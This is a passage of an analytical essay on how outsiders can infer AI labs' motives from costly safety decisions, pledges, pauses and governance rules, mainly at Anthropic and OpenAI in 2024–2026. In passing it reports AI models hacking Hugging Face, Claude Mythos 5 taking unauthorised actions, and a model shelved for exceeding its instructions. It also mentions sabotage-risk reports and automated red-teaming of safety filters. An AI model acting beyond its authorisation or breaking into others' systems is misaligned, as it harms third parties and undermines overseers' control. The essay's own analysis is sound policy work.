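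Lawsuits also produce a biased selection of documents. Musk's side looked for evidence of betrayal and OpenAI's side looked for evidence that he had agreed, so neither had any reason to publish a document that was dull or that embarrassed both. Brockman's full notes were under seal when the judge quoted them. Some things were never written down. In December 2018, Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email".

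People can also deceive themselves in private, as the experiments with sellers' agents showed. When Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI referred to sharing the benefits, he was answering a serious objection to a policy his company had announced three weeks earlier. His definition let OpenAI keep the name, go on attracting researchers with its openness, and stop sharing whenever it chose. An outsider who finds the same definition in a private email and a court filing can be fairly confident that OpenAI didn't make it up for the court. Sutskever may well have believed it, but he could still have been drawn to it in 2016 because it was convenient.

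## Costly choices as evidence of motive

Emails and memos can show what people at a lab believed, but holding a convenient belief requires no sacrifice. An outsider can learn more from costly signals, provided she works out what the lab got in return.

### When a sacrifice is informative

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful. This works when less able people would have found the degree too much trouble to earn. Similarly, a safety measure is evidence of an AI lab's commitment to its mission if a lab without that mission would have found the measure too expensive.

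Let c be the cost of the measure to the lab, and g whatever the lab gains from it, such as goodwill, recruits or fewer lawsuits. Let m be the value the lab places on making AI safer for its own sake. A lab that cares only about money has an m of zero, so it takes the measure only if g is greater than c. A lab with a safety mission takes it if g + m is greater than c. The measure tells the two labs apart only in this range:

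> g < c < g + m

Suppose a delay would cost either of two labs $500 million. The lab with a safety mission values the extra safety at $400 million, and the other doesn't value it at all. If the delay also earns $300 million in goodwill, only the lab with the mission will delay. If it earns $600 million, both will, and an outsider learns nothing about their motives. If it earns $50 million, neither will, so a lab that refuses to delay may still care about safety.

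Nobody publishes these figures, so an outsider has to ask rougher questions.

1. How large was the cost, compared with the lab's resources?
2. Who bore it? Executives give up little if the loss falls on customers.
3. Could the lab have avoided it? A court order or a shortage of chips would stop any lab, whatever its motives.
4. What did the lab gain?

### Pledges that outsiders can score

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed scoring scheme, based on eight commitments that companies made in 2023, to grade what 16 companies had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

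A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke the commitment, because the company might guard its weights well and tell nobody. A high score is also weak evidence of motive, because a lab can earn many of the points by publishing documents, which takes little effort and is good for its image.

OpenAI made a more expensive promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new Superalignment team over the next four years. The team would study how to control AI much smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

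This missed pledge is more revealing than several easy ones that OpenAI kept, because giving chips to the team left fewer for products. OpenAI had not said how much the team would get each year, so it could have claimed that most of the 20% was still to come. That defence became much weaker once it disbanded the team. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided its chips, and they learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked.

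### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, and Dario Amodei argued publicly over whether Anthropic's conduct matched its mission. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Calvin was unhappy with Anthropic's response to the leak of a bill it had drafted for Congress. Amodei answered on 21 October with decisions from the past year that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) set out lists of Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's answers. The rows below follow the order of each list and don't match criticisms to answers.

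| Calvin's criticisms | Decisions Amodei calls costly |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Support for SB 53, California's AI safety law |
| Computing deals worth $500 billion | Very strict filters on biology |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Holding back Mythos-class models until June |
| Heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research | An essay arguing that governments should be able to block releases |
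| RSP version 3.0, without the pledge to pause | The dispute with the Pentagon |
| A separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | Support for limits on chip exports to China |
| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking incidents on misconfigured tests | Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Long public reports on the risks of its models |
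| A draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law | A 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund |

Amodei replied that the first four criticisms describe ordinary business and predate his September call for the industry to slow down. He defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He took responsibility for the last three matters and conceded that Anthropic could have handled them better.

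He is right that outsiders can learn little from the first four, since they fit a safety motive and a commercial one equally well. His criticism of the draft bill is more serious, partly because Anthropic wrote the bill for congressional staff and the public saw it only through a leak. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Critics also said it would override parts of SB 53, which is the first item on Amodei's own list.

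If Anthropic had accepted political damage to support that law and then tried to replace part of it with something weaker, the original support would be weaker evidence of its motives. But a draft bill is an opening position in a negotiation, and Mowshowitz thought this one was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would change the language on state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

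### Mythos, biology and the Pentagon

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. In the meantime, it offered them only to a limited group of cyber defence partners while it built stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei says that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense, and that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

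Anthropic gave up four months of general sales of its best model, a large cost in this industry, and Amodei mentions no law that required the delay. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait, because a wave of crimes committed with Claude would have brought lawsuits and regulation. A purely commercial company would have had the same fear, though it might have accepted weaker safeguards and launched earlier.

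How much Anthropic gave up by waiting also depends on whether it could have served the model widely in February. If it didn't have enough chips until June, it gave up very little. This may be one of the cases in which, as Mowshowitz suspects, circumstances left Anthropic little choice. Records of the company's computing capacity that spring, and of the date when the new safeguards were ready, would help settle this for Mythos. Tech Trenches adds that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. If so, the restriction protected the public less well than intended, but Anthropic gave up just as much.

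The biology filters are easier for outsiders to examine. Any filter will let some dangerous requests through and block some harmless ones, and reducing the first error usually increases the second. Suppose ten of every million biology questions are dangerous. One setting might catch nine of them and block 1,000 harmless questions, while a stricter one catches all ten and blocks 20,000. Anthropic has chosen a strict setting. Amodei says that biologists joke about it, that competitors use it to sell their own models, and that months of work haven't solved the problem.

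A company without a safety mission would also want a filter, since an attack planned with its model could ruin the company. But if competitors attract customers with looser filters, commercial caution alone doesn't seem to require one as strict as Anthropic's. The evidence of motive is therefore how much stricter Anthropic's filter is than theirs. Anyone can measure this by asking each company's models the same harmless questions and counting the refusals. Scientists lose a useful tool, but Anthropic also loses their business every day. This continuing loss makes the filters the best evidence of the three, although some of the refusals may come from poor engineering rather than choice.

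Anthropic risked the most in the Pentagon dispute of February 2026, when it refused to give up limits on military use of its models. Amodei wrote that the company's public stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future". Outsiders should judge the refusal by the risk Anthropic faced at the time, which it could have avoided by agreeing, regardless of the outcome. The refusal may also have won over customers and recruits who disliked the government's demands, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that.

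The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk a great deal for a principle. But that principle was about how a government may use AI, while the company's critics mostly doubt that it would stop building more dangerous models. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same week as the Pentagon's deadline, so a company can hold firm on government use of its models while loosening its commitments about when to stop building them.

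### Whether any decision can look selfish

Amodei also points out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his nine decisions. He has a point, because a critic who finds greed behind every possible choice has made the accusation impossible to disprove. However, some ulterior motives explain a decision much better than others. A wish to look responsible would easily explain why a company publishes long reports, but less easily why it keeps filters that irritate its paying customers.

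Support for chip export limits is among the weaker items on Amodei's list, since those limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He says this position has caused problems with business partners the company depends on. Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms costs the company sales more directly. He believes Anthropic was the first frontier company to refuse these sales, including to firms that operate through other countries, and is still the only one. If so, the comparison with its competitors makes a purely commercial explanation less likely.

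Both men also chose which items to list, and neither list includes the number of opportunities. Nine sacrifices out of ten opportunities would be impressive, while nine out of ninety would suggest that the company usually chose against safety. To count the opportunities, someone would have to decide which choices qualify before looking at how they turned out. Only Anthropic has the records for the most useful set, which would be every case in a given year in which its safety staff recommended something that would reduce revenue, with a count of how often management agreed.

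More simply, outsiders could use public information to list every frontier release, safety policy revision and bill the company lobbied on, then have people with no stake in the dispute judge what the company gave up and gained with each decision. The list would omit unannounced choices, but neither Calvin nor Amodei would be picking the examples.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic then disclosed its own pause. Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5.

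These pauses are weak evidence of a safety mission. A company that cared only about profit would also want to stop its models from breaking into other people's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits. A pause would be stronger evidence if it lasted well beyond the time needed to fix the immediate fault. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests. Shelving a nearly finished product costs more than a short break in training, but this decision could also have been commercial, since customers might not have wanted an agent that exceeded its instructions.

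The measures Anthropic announced on 30 November are harder to interpret, because Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay in training. News reports often described the measures as one pause, but they had different terms.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Sales of models already released |
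| Pretraining of the next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring and controls | Limited use by staff |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Work on alignment, security and safety |

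*Pretraining* is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic paused because it wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January doesn't satisfy him.

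Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, revenue grows by about 19% in six weeks. As a rough estimate, if new models caused all of this growth, releasing each one six weeks late would lower revenue by about 16%, or some $2.6 billion a quarter at the third-quarter level.

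That estimate is probably too high, because growth has other causes and a company can make up some lost time. It could be too low if customers left for a competitor and stayed. Anthropic could afford the loss either way, since it had $131 billion on hand. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note that the continuing smaller-scale research would offset part of the delay. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work. In that case, the delay would have cost it very little.

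In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a rapid acceleration of that research. These are estimates of how much the measures might reduce the danger, so they don't contradict Amodei, who was describing the cost to Anthropic. The cost is what bears on motive, but a company that chose a costly measure with little effect on the danger might have chosen it for how it looked.

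Anthropic also had commercial reasons to protect its models. In the prospectus for its share sale, the company said it had delayed pretraining to strengthen safeguards against the theft of model weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Stolen weights could help terrorists or a hostile state, but they would also let a competitor copy the company's most valuable asset, which any AI company would want to prevent. The work on alignment is somewhat better evidence of a safety motive, although customers also prefer models that follow instructions.

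Anthropic disclosed the delay in training in its prospectus on 26 October and warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Investors therefore knew about the delay before they bought, although the date of Amodei's essay might suggest that they learned of it only afterwards. Companies must disclose serious risks in a prospectus, so Anthropic deserves little credit for the disclosure, but it did decide on the delay while the sale was still pending.

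*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay. Investors may have welcomed the news or not minded it. Tech Trenches points out that index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the cost of the delay.

Anthropic also had a political reason to act. Less than a month earlier, voters had shown their anger at AI in the midterm elections, and the new Democratic majority in the House had made regulation a priority. In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress for rules that would slow the whole industry, and a company that has already slowed down can argue for such rules more convincingly. Tech Trenches argues that the rules would be a heavier burden on companies trying to catch up than on a company that has just raised $81 billion. That may be true, but a lab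 that cared only about safety would also want its competitors to follow them.

Former supporters were also attacking Anthropic. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company therefore had more to gain from visible restraint in November than a year earlier.

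Two of Anthropic's measures are better evidence of its motives than the six weeks. The company has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work. Constantin reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that more than 100 others are following them, including several of the most senior people in charge of capabilities. Those people are scarce, and colleagues would notice if they hadn't really changed jobs. Anthropic also stopped general releases that it could have sold. But it had launched new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and the pause has no published end date, so outsiders can't yet tell how much revenue it will lose.

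Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the dates. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. The newsletter still argues that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Jacob Young, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, expects that an employee would speak out if the company were using the announcement as cover.

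Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's critics, has said publicly that he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic made a long and costly pause. The six-week delay in training was probably costly, but it is hard to call long when research continued and the main competitor had also slowed down that autumn. The pause on general releases could meet his condition if it lasts for months. His promise has the same defect as many of the labs' own pledges, since he and Anthropic's defenders can disagree about what counts as long.

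### Acting on stated beliefs

Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, asks whether a lab's conduct follows from its leaders' stated beliefs. This test assumes the leaders mean what they say, so it does not require guessing at hidden motives.

RogerDearnaley, who also commented on StanislavKrym's post, says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster from AI at around 15% to 25%. Most people would not accept that much risk for themselves, let alone create it and expose others to it. RogerDearnaley argues that continuing can still be rational if, for example, things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. In that case, if the others won't stop, Anthropic would make the world less safe by leaving the race.

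The argument works only if Anthropic's participation changes the outcome enough. Suppose Anthropic has a one in four chance of finishing first if it stays in the race. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60%, or 65%, compared with 60% if it stops. If its presence also speeds up the race and so lowers everyone's chances by five percentage points, the advantage disappears. Amodei, who chooses the estimates, can therefore pass Soares's test with one set and fail it with another that is only slightly different.

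In his essay, Amodei writes that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. To prevent this, he wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. Amodei could reply that a company acting alone loses ground to its competitors, whereas a law would hold everyone back. That position is consistent, but it means that Anthropic's voluntary conduct shows how much safety it will provide when its competitors don't have to do the same, which is less than its chief executive thinks the world needs.

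Past sacrifices may also be a poor predictor of whether a lab would make the most important one. In a reply to RogerDearnaley, Afterimage doubts that Amodei would fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for very little gain. The temptation would be much greater if Anthropic were a few months from building AI far smarter than people. Amodei says the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders could hold him to that only if they knew in advance what evidence would convince him.

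## Commitments designed so that later changes can be judged

How much outsiders learn when a lab breaks a pledge depends largely on how the lab wrote it. If the lab named the conditions, the people who decide and the consequences of backing out, outsiders can infer something about its reasons from a later change. Almost anything a lab does later will be consistent with a promise only to act responsibly.

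### Why a free hand weakens a promise

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why people doubt promises that the promiser can drop at will. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. But people can see that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer building dams to letting the residents drown, so they build anyway. Each of the government's decisions is sensible at the time, but it still ends up with houses on the flood plain.

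A pledge to pause has the same weakness. It helps the lab as soon as the lab publishes it, by attracting cautious staff and reassuring legislators. By the time the pledge requires a pause, the lab has already had those benefits, and pausing would mostly hurt it. A shrewd engineer would foresee this and give the pledge little weight from the start.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should bind themselves with rules, but a rule can be badly wrong in circumstances nobody foresaw. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) studies a compromise in which a government hands control of inflation to a central banker who is stricter than it is, but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. Lohmann showed that the best penalty is above zero but limited, so that the government keeps its commitment except in extreme circumstances.

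In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues for flexibility at AI labs because AI changes fast and a binding commitment can tie a company to measures that turn out not to help safety. He still wants "some friction" when Anthropic revises its policy, but less than he met in the year it took to replace the old one. thezvi points out that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, and concludes that "the central principle is trust".

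Suppose a lab breaks a pledge only when the benefit to the lab exceeds c, the cost of breaking it. Each year, the benefit is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 billion, so an outsider's best guess beforehand is $500 million.

| Cost of breaking the pledge (c) | Chance of a break in a given year | Average benefit when the lab breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 99% | $505 million |
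| $800 million | 20% | $900 million |

When c is close to zero, a break barely changes the outsider's guess. A break when c is $800 million shows her that the lab had a strong reason, but the reason could be a huge contract or an imminent disaster, and the size of c doesn't help her tell which.

A commitment can help separate commercial reasons from protective ones only if breaking it costs a lab more when its reason is commercial. For example, a lab could promise to give away the first year's profit from any model it breaks its pledge in order to release. A lab that wanted the sales would then gain much less by breaking the pledge, while a lab that believed the release would protect the public would still have its reason. The test is imperfect because a commercial lab might accept a year without profit to win customers for later.

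In Lohmann's model, the central banker knows when the government would overrule her, so in extreme times she gives way just enough to prevent it. The equivalent at a lab would be a safety officer who reports that a model is slightly below a threshold because she expects management to override any harsher finding. Outsiders would see no breach of the lab's pledge. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities suggests this is a realistic worry.

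### What medicine learned from registering trials

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with clinical trials. If a useless drug is tested on twenty independent measures of health, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. A team that chose its measure after seeing the results could report a benefit more often than not. To prevent this, researchers now publicly register their main outcome before the trial begins. They may amend it, but they are supposed to date and explain the change, and an amendment is much more credible if they made it before anyone had seen the results.

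Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American government-funded trials on heart disease in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). A significant benefit was reported in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began to register such trials, but in only two of the 25 published later. Other practices changed in the same period, but such a steep fall suggests that the freedom to choose which outcomes to report had greatly affected the earlier results.

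But registration didn't stop the switching. COMPare, a project led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The team accepted any change that the researchers had declared, but still found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of 67 trials. On average, researchers had correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had specified in advance, and had added about five undeclared outcomes per trial. The team wrote to the journals about all 58. The journals published 23 of the letters, half of them more than three months later.

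All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires researchers to declare such changes, but outsiders had to compare documents to find out how often researchers ignored it. Similarly, AI labs' unannounced edits came to light mainly because Zhu compared their policies line by line. Pledges are also harder to check than trials. A trial ends on a known date with one set of results, but a lab tests new models all the time and can nearly always say it changed a rule with future models in mind.

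### Triggers and escape clauses

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its next tier of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. Outsiders could check this because Anthropic would announce when it put ASL-3 into force. According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. It released its first ASL-3 model 52 days later, without a public definition of ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that when a journalist asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

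Because the trigger was observable, an outsider can establish that Anthropic withdrew the rule less than two months before it would have had to follow it. An outsider could not have done so if the company had only promised to define future safeguards "in good time". Anthropic's argument about levels may well be right, and it did promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

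Exact numbers make even small breaches visible. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse.

A trigger can contain numbers and still be hard to observe. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Most of the data needed to check this is available only to Anthropic. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and has reworded it twice since February 2026. The July rewording excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed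 up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays steady. This narrows the threshold but makes it easier to check, because the actual pace of progress is easier to measure than the pace there would have been without AI.

Escape clauses also need to be written so that their use can be judged later. The wording METR suggested in 2023, which *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces, would let a company continue scaling if other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted other ways to prevent them. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. This would prevent a lab from invoking the clause quietly, but the lab would still judge for itself how dangerous its competitors were. A stricter clause would name the evidence required to invoke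 it, such as a competitor's own published test results, or a government institute's finding that the competitor had crossed the same threshold without the safeguard.

A good clause also specifies what happens when evidence is missing. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Under version 3.4, being ahead obliges Anthropic to delay a highly capable model only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, so it has no such duty when it is uncertain about competitors. Karnofsky argues that if Anthropic had to pause whenever it lacked evidence about its competitors, it might have to make a major sacrifice that nobody thought good for the world. His point is reasonable, but under this rule outsiders will rarely be able to say that the duty applied.

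### Notice, tests in progress and sealed statements

Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. If it had to give 60 days' notice, critics could object before the change took effect, and everyone could see whether the lab was holding a launch until then. A lab sometimes needs to act faster, so it could reserve the right to make an emergency change immediately, provided the change lapsed after 60 days unless the board publicly confirmed it.

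A lab should also not loosen a rule while testing a model against it, for the same reason that researchers shouldn't change the outcome a trial measures after seeing the data. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better matched the threat. It put its Mythos-class models on general sale the following month.

The revision is hard to classify as tighter or looser. Anthropic's roadmap still uses the February wording, which focuses on models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough. A model could therefore meet either threshold without meeting the other. Anthropic could have removed any suspicion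 by judging every model already in testing against both wordings and publishing both results.

Some conditions are awkward to publish in advance. A lab that announced exactly when it would pause might help a competitor plan around the pause, or tempt its own staff to keep the evidence just below the threshold. Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and says he may turn it into a public piece. He has very low confidence that anyone could describe those circumstances well enough to make them binding.

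Karnofsky could make the document useful as evidence, without making it binding, by publishing its *cryptographic hash* now and the document itself in, say, two years. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. It reveals nothing useful about the text, but changing a single letter would produce a different hash, so readers could confirm that he hadn't altered the document. They could then compare his conditions with what Anthropic had done. The conditions would be his rather than the company's, but he led the work on its policy.

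Someone could also cheat with sealed statements by sealing ten different documents and later releasing only the one that made him look wise, or by never releasing any. To prevent this, he would need to say at the start how many he had sealed and when he would open them.

### Anthropic's roadmap after eight months

Anthropic's roadmap is the closest thing the industry has to a trial registry. Anthropic describes its goals as public targets, not "hard commitments", but most have a date and many have a stated level of confidence. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed, changed or retired goals, shows the original wording beside the outcome. Anthropic even logs the correction of a mistyped deadline.

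Anthropic's goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards shows how much such an archive helps. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with people who had been offered rewards to get past the company's filters. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and tied once. It took a day or two instead of weeks or months.

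This is a strong result, and Anthropic reached it almost three months early. But the original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison used only filters against biological ones. Anthropic also didn't specify a measure in the original goal. It promised to report whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It published the 24-way comparison together with the result, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose that measure beforehand. COMPare would have asked about both points in a clinical trial.

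Anthropic's goal on alignment went less well. The company had planned, by 1 October 2026, to check a sample of its training data systematically against Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, and to test thoroughly its own arguments that its models were aligned. On 19 October it retired the goal, explaining that the data checks had found nothing its existing reviews had missed and that it had tested its arguments "not as extensively as we had intended".

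The finding about the data checks is a good reason to stop doing them. The shortfall in testing is closer to what Anthropic said it would strive to avoid, which is lowering a goal because it "simply can't execute". Anthropic still assesses each model's alignment and says it will publish more about its thinking. But the roadmap currently has no dated alignment goal, even though Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It will be easy to check whether Anthropic sets a replacement goal before then.

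The archive also records a case where Anthropic changed its mind in favour of stricter security. In May, it postponed a study of extreme security measures from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more basic improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had skipped the physical security part of the study, but on the main question, network isolation, it moved towards the more demanding option after doing the work.

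GovAI objects that Anthropic sets these goals and grades itself on them. Its reviewers suggest that the company could easily commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of money for each goal. Outsiders could then tell whether Anthropic missed a target because it tried and failed or because it moved the people elsewhere. Some newer goals are also nearly impossible to miss. One is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for governing the pace of AI development or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to publish one.

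### Who approves a change

Anthropic has strict rules about who outside the company may review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, nor can the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their organisation. They also can't be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at Anthropic. But these rules don't apply to the people who decide whether to change the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it.

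Since Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, the board has had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing it. When Anthropic introduced the Trust that year, it said that the trustees had no financial stake and would eventually choose a majority of the board, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the Trust without the trustees' consent. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and can block a Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing. However, it can't veto a new version of the policy. The board could remove these powers after consulting the Trust, so the trustees' main protection is their influence over who sits on the board.

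The OpenAI Foundation has more direct power. In the October 2025 restructuring, it kept the right to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors, so it controls the board despite owning only 26% of the shares. Its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

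On paper, these are stronger powers than the Trust's. But the two boards had nearly the same members when the restructuring took effect, and the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. Although the foundation has no shareholders, it can give away more money if the company earns more. Its directors could sincerely believe that a launch served the mission because the revenue would pay for medical research.

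It would be better if the approvers held no shares, though the agents in Moore's experiments favoured their clients even when paid a fixed fee. Requiring approvers to publish their reasons, including any dissent, would help more, because outsiders could then compare those reasons with what happened later.

### "We would stop"

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". As it stands, nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this promise. He doesn't say whose belief counts, what evidence would change it, how safe is safe enough, or which activities would stop. A checkable version might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

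> Every six months, five outside assessors, chosen by the Trust and with no financial interest in Anthropic, will estimate the chance that the company's next generation of models will cause a catastrophe despite the planned safeguards. Anthropic will publish the estimates. If the median is above 1%, or if three assessors say they lack the evidence to give an estimate, Anthropic will stop training more capable models within 14 days. It will resume when the median is 1% or lower. Loosening this rule will require the Trust's consent and 90 days' notice, and the change will not apply to a model already in training.

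A full version would have to define "catastrophe" and "more capable". Amodei would probably object that it lets five people halt the company based on guesses while its competitors carry on. Anthropic could adopt a weaker version in which its own leaders publish their estimate twice a year and name the evidence that would raise it. They would have to explain themselves but would not have to stop. Outsiders would at least notice if the estimate rose and nothing changed.

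Even choosing the number would be informative. Amodei writes that with the right choices the risks can be made "very small", but he has reportedly put the chance of disaster from AI as high as 25%. Both can be true if he expects most of the danger to come from other developers or from bad choices people can still avoid. A separate figure for Anthropic's own models would show whether he means this.

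### Rewarding a lab for not looking

One objection to hard triggers is that they give a lab a reason not to find danger. This objection contributed to Anthropic's decision to withdraw its pledge to pause.

The strength of this objection depends on what happens if the lab doesn't test. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of finding a danger, and a pause would cost $1 billion. If the lab must pause only when the test finds a danger, testing has an expected cost of $200 million and not testing costs nothing. If the lab must also pause when it can't show that the model is safe, not testing costs the full $1 billion, so testing is cheaper.

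Version 2.2 worked in this second way, so unclear results were enough to make Anthropic switch on its ASL-3 safeguards. But such a rule only moves the pressure from running the test to interpreting it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final decision on interpretation. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The determination may have been right, but the people who made it worked for the company that would have borne the consequences of a different finding.

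The assessors in the rewritten pledge would have less reason to lean that way, since they would lose nothing from a pause. They might lean toward a pause instead, because people would blame them for a disaster but hardly notice a pause that wasn't needed. A lab could also attach smaller consequences to weaker evidence. Although Anthropic didn't think Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A lab will admit uncertainty more readily if it then has to write a report than if it has to give up a year of training. But a report, unlike a pause, does nothing by itself to stop a dangerous model.

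## Disclosure duties and outside inspection

A carefully written pledge helps outsiders only if they find out when a lab changes it and can check the reason. California and the European Union now require labs to disclose some of this information. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators into its offices, and in October 2026 it had to describe itself to investors who could sue over a false statement.

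### What the law requires when a policy changes

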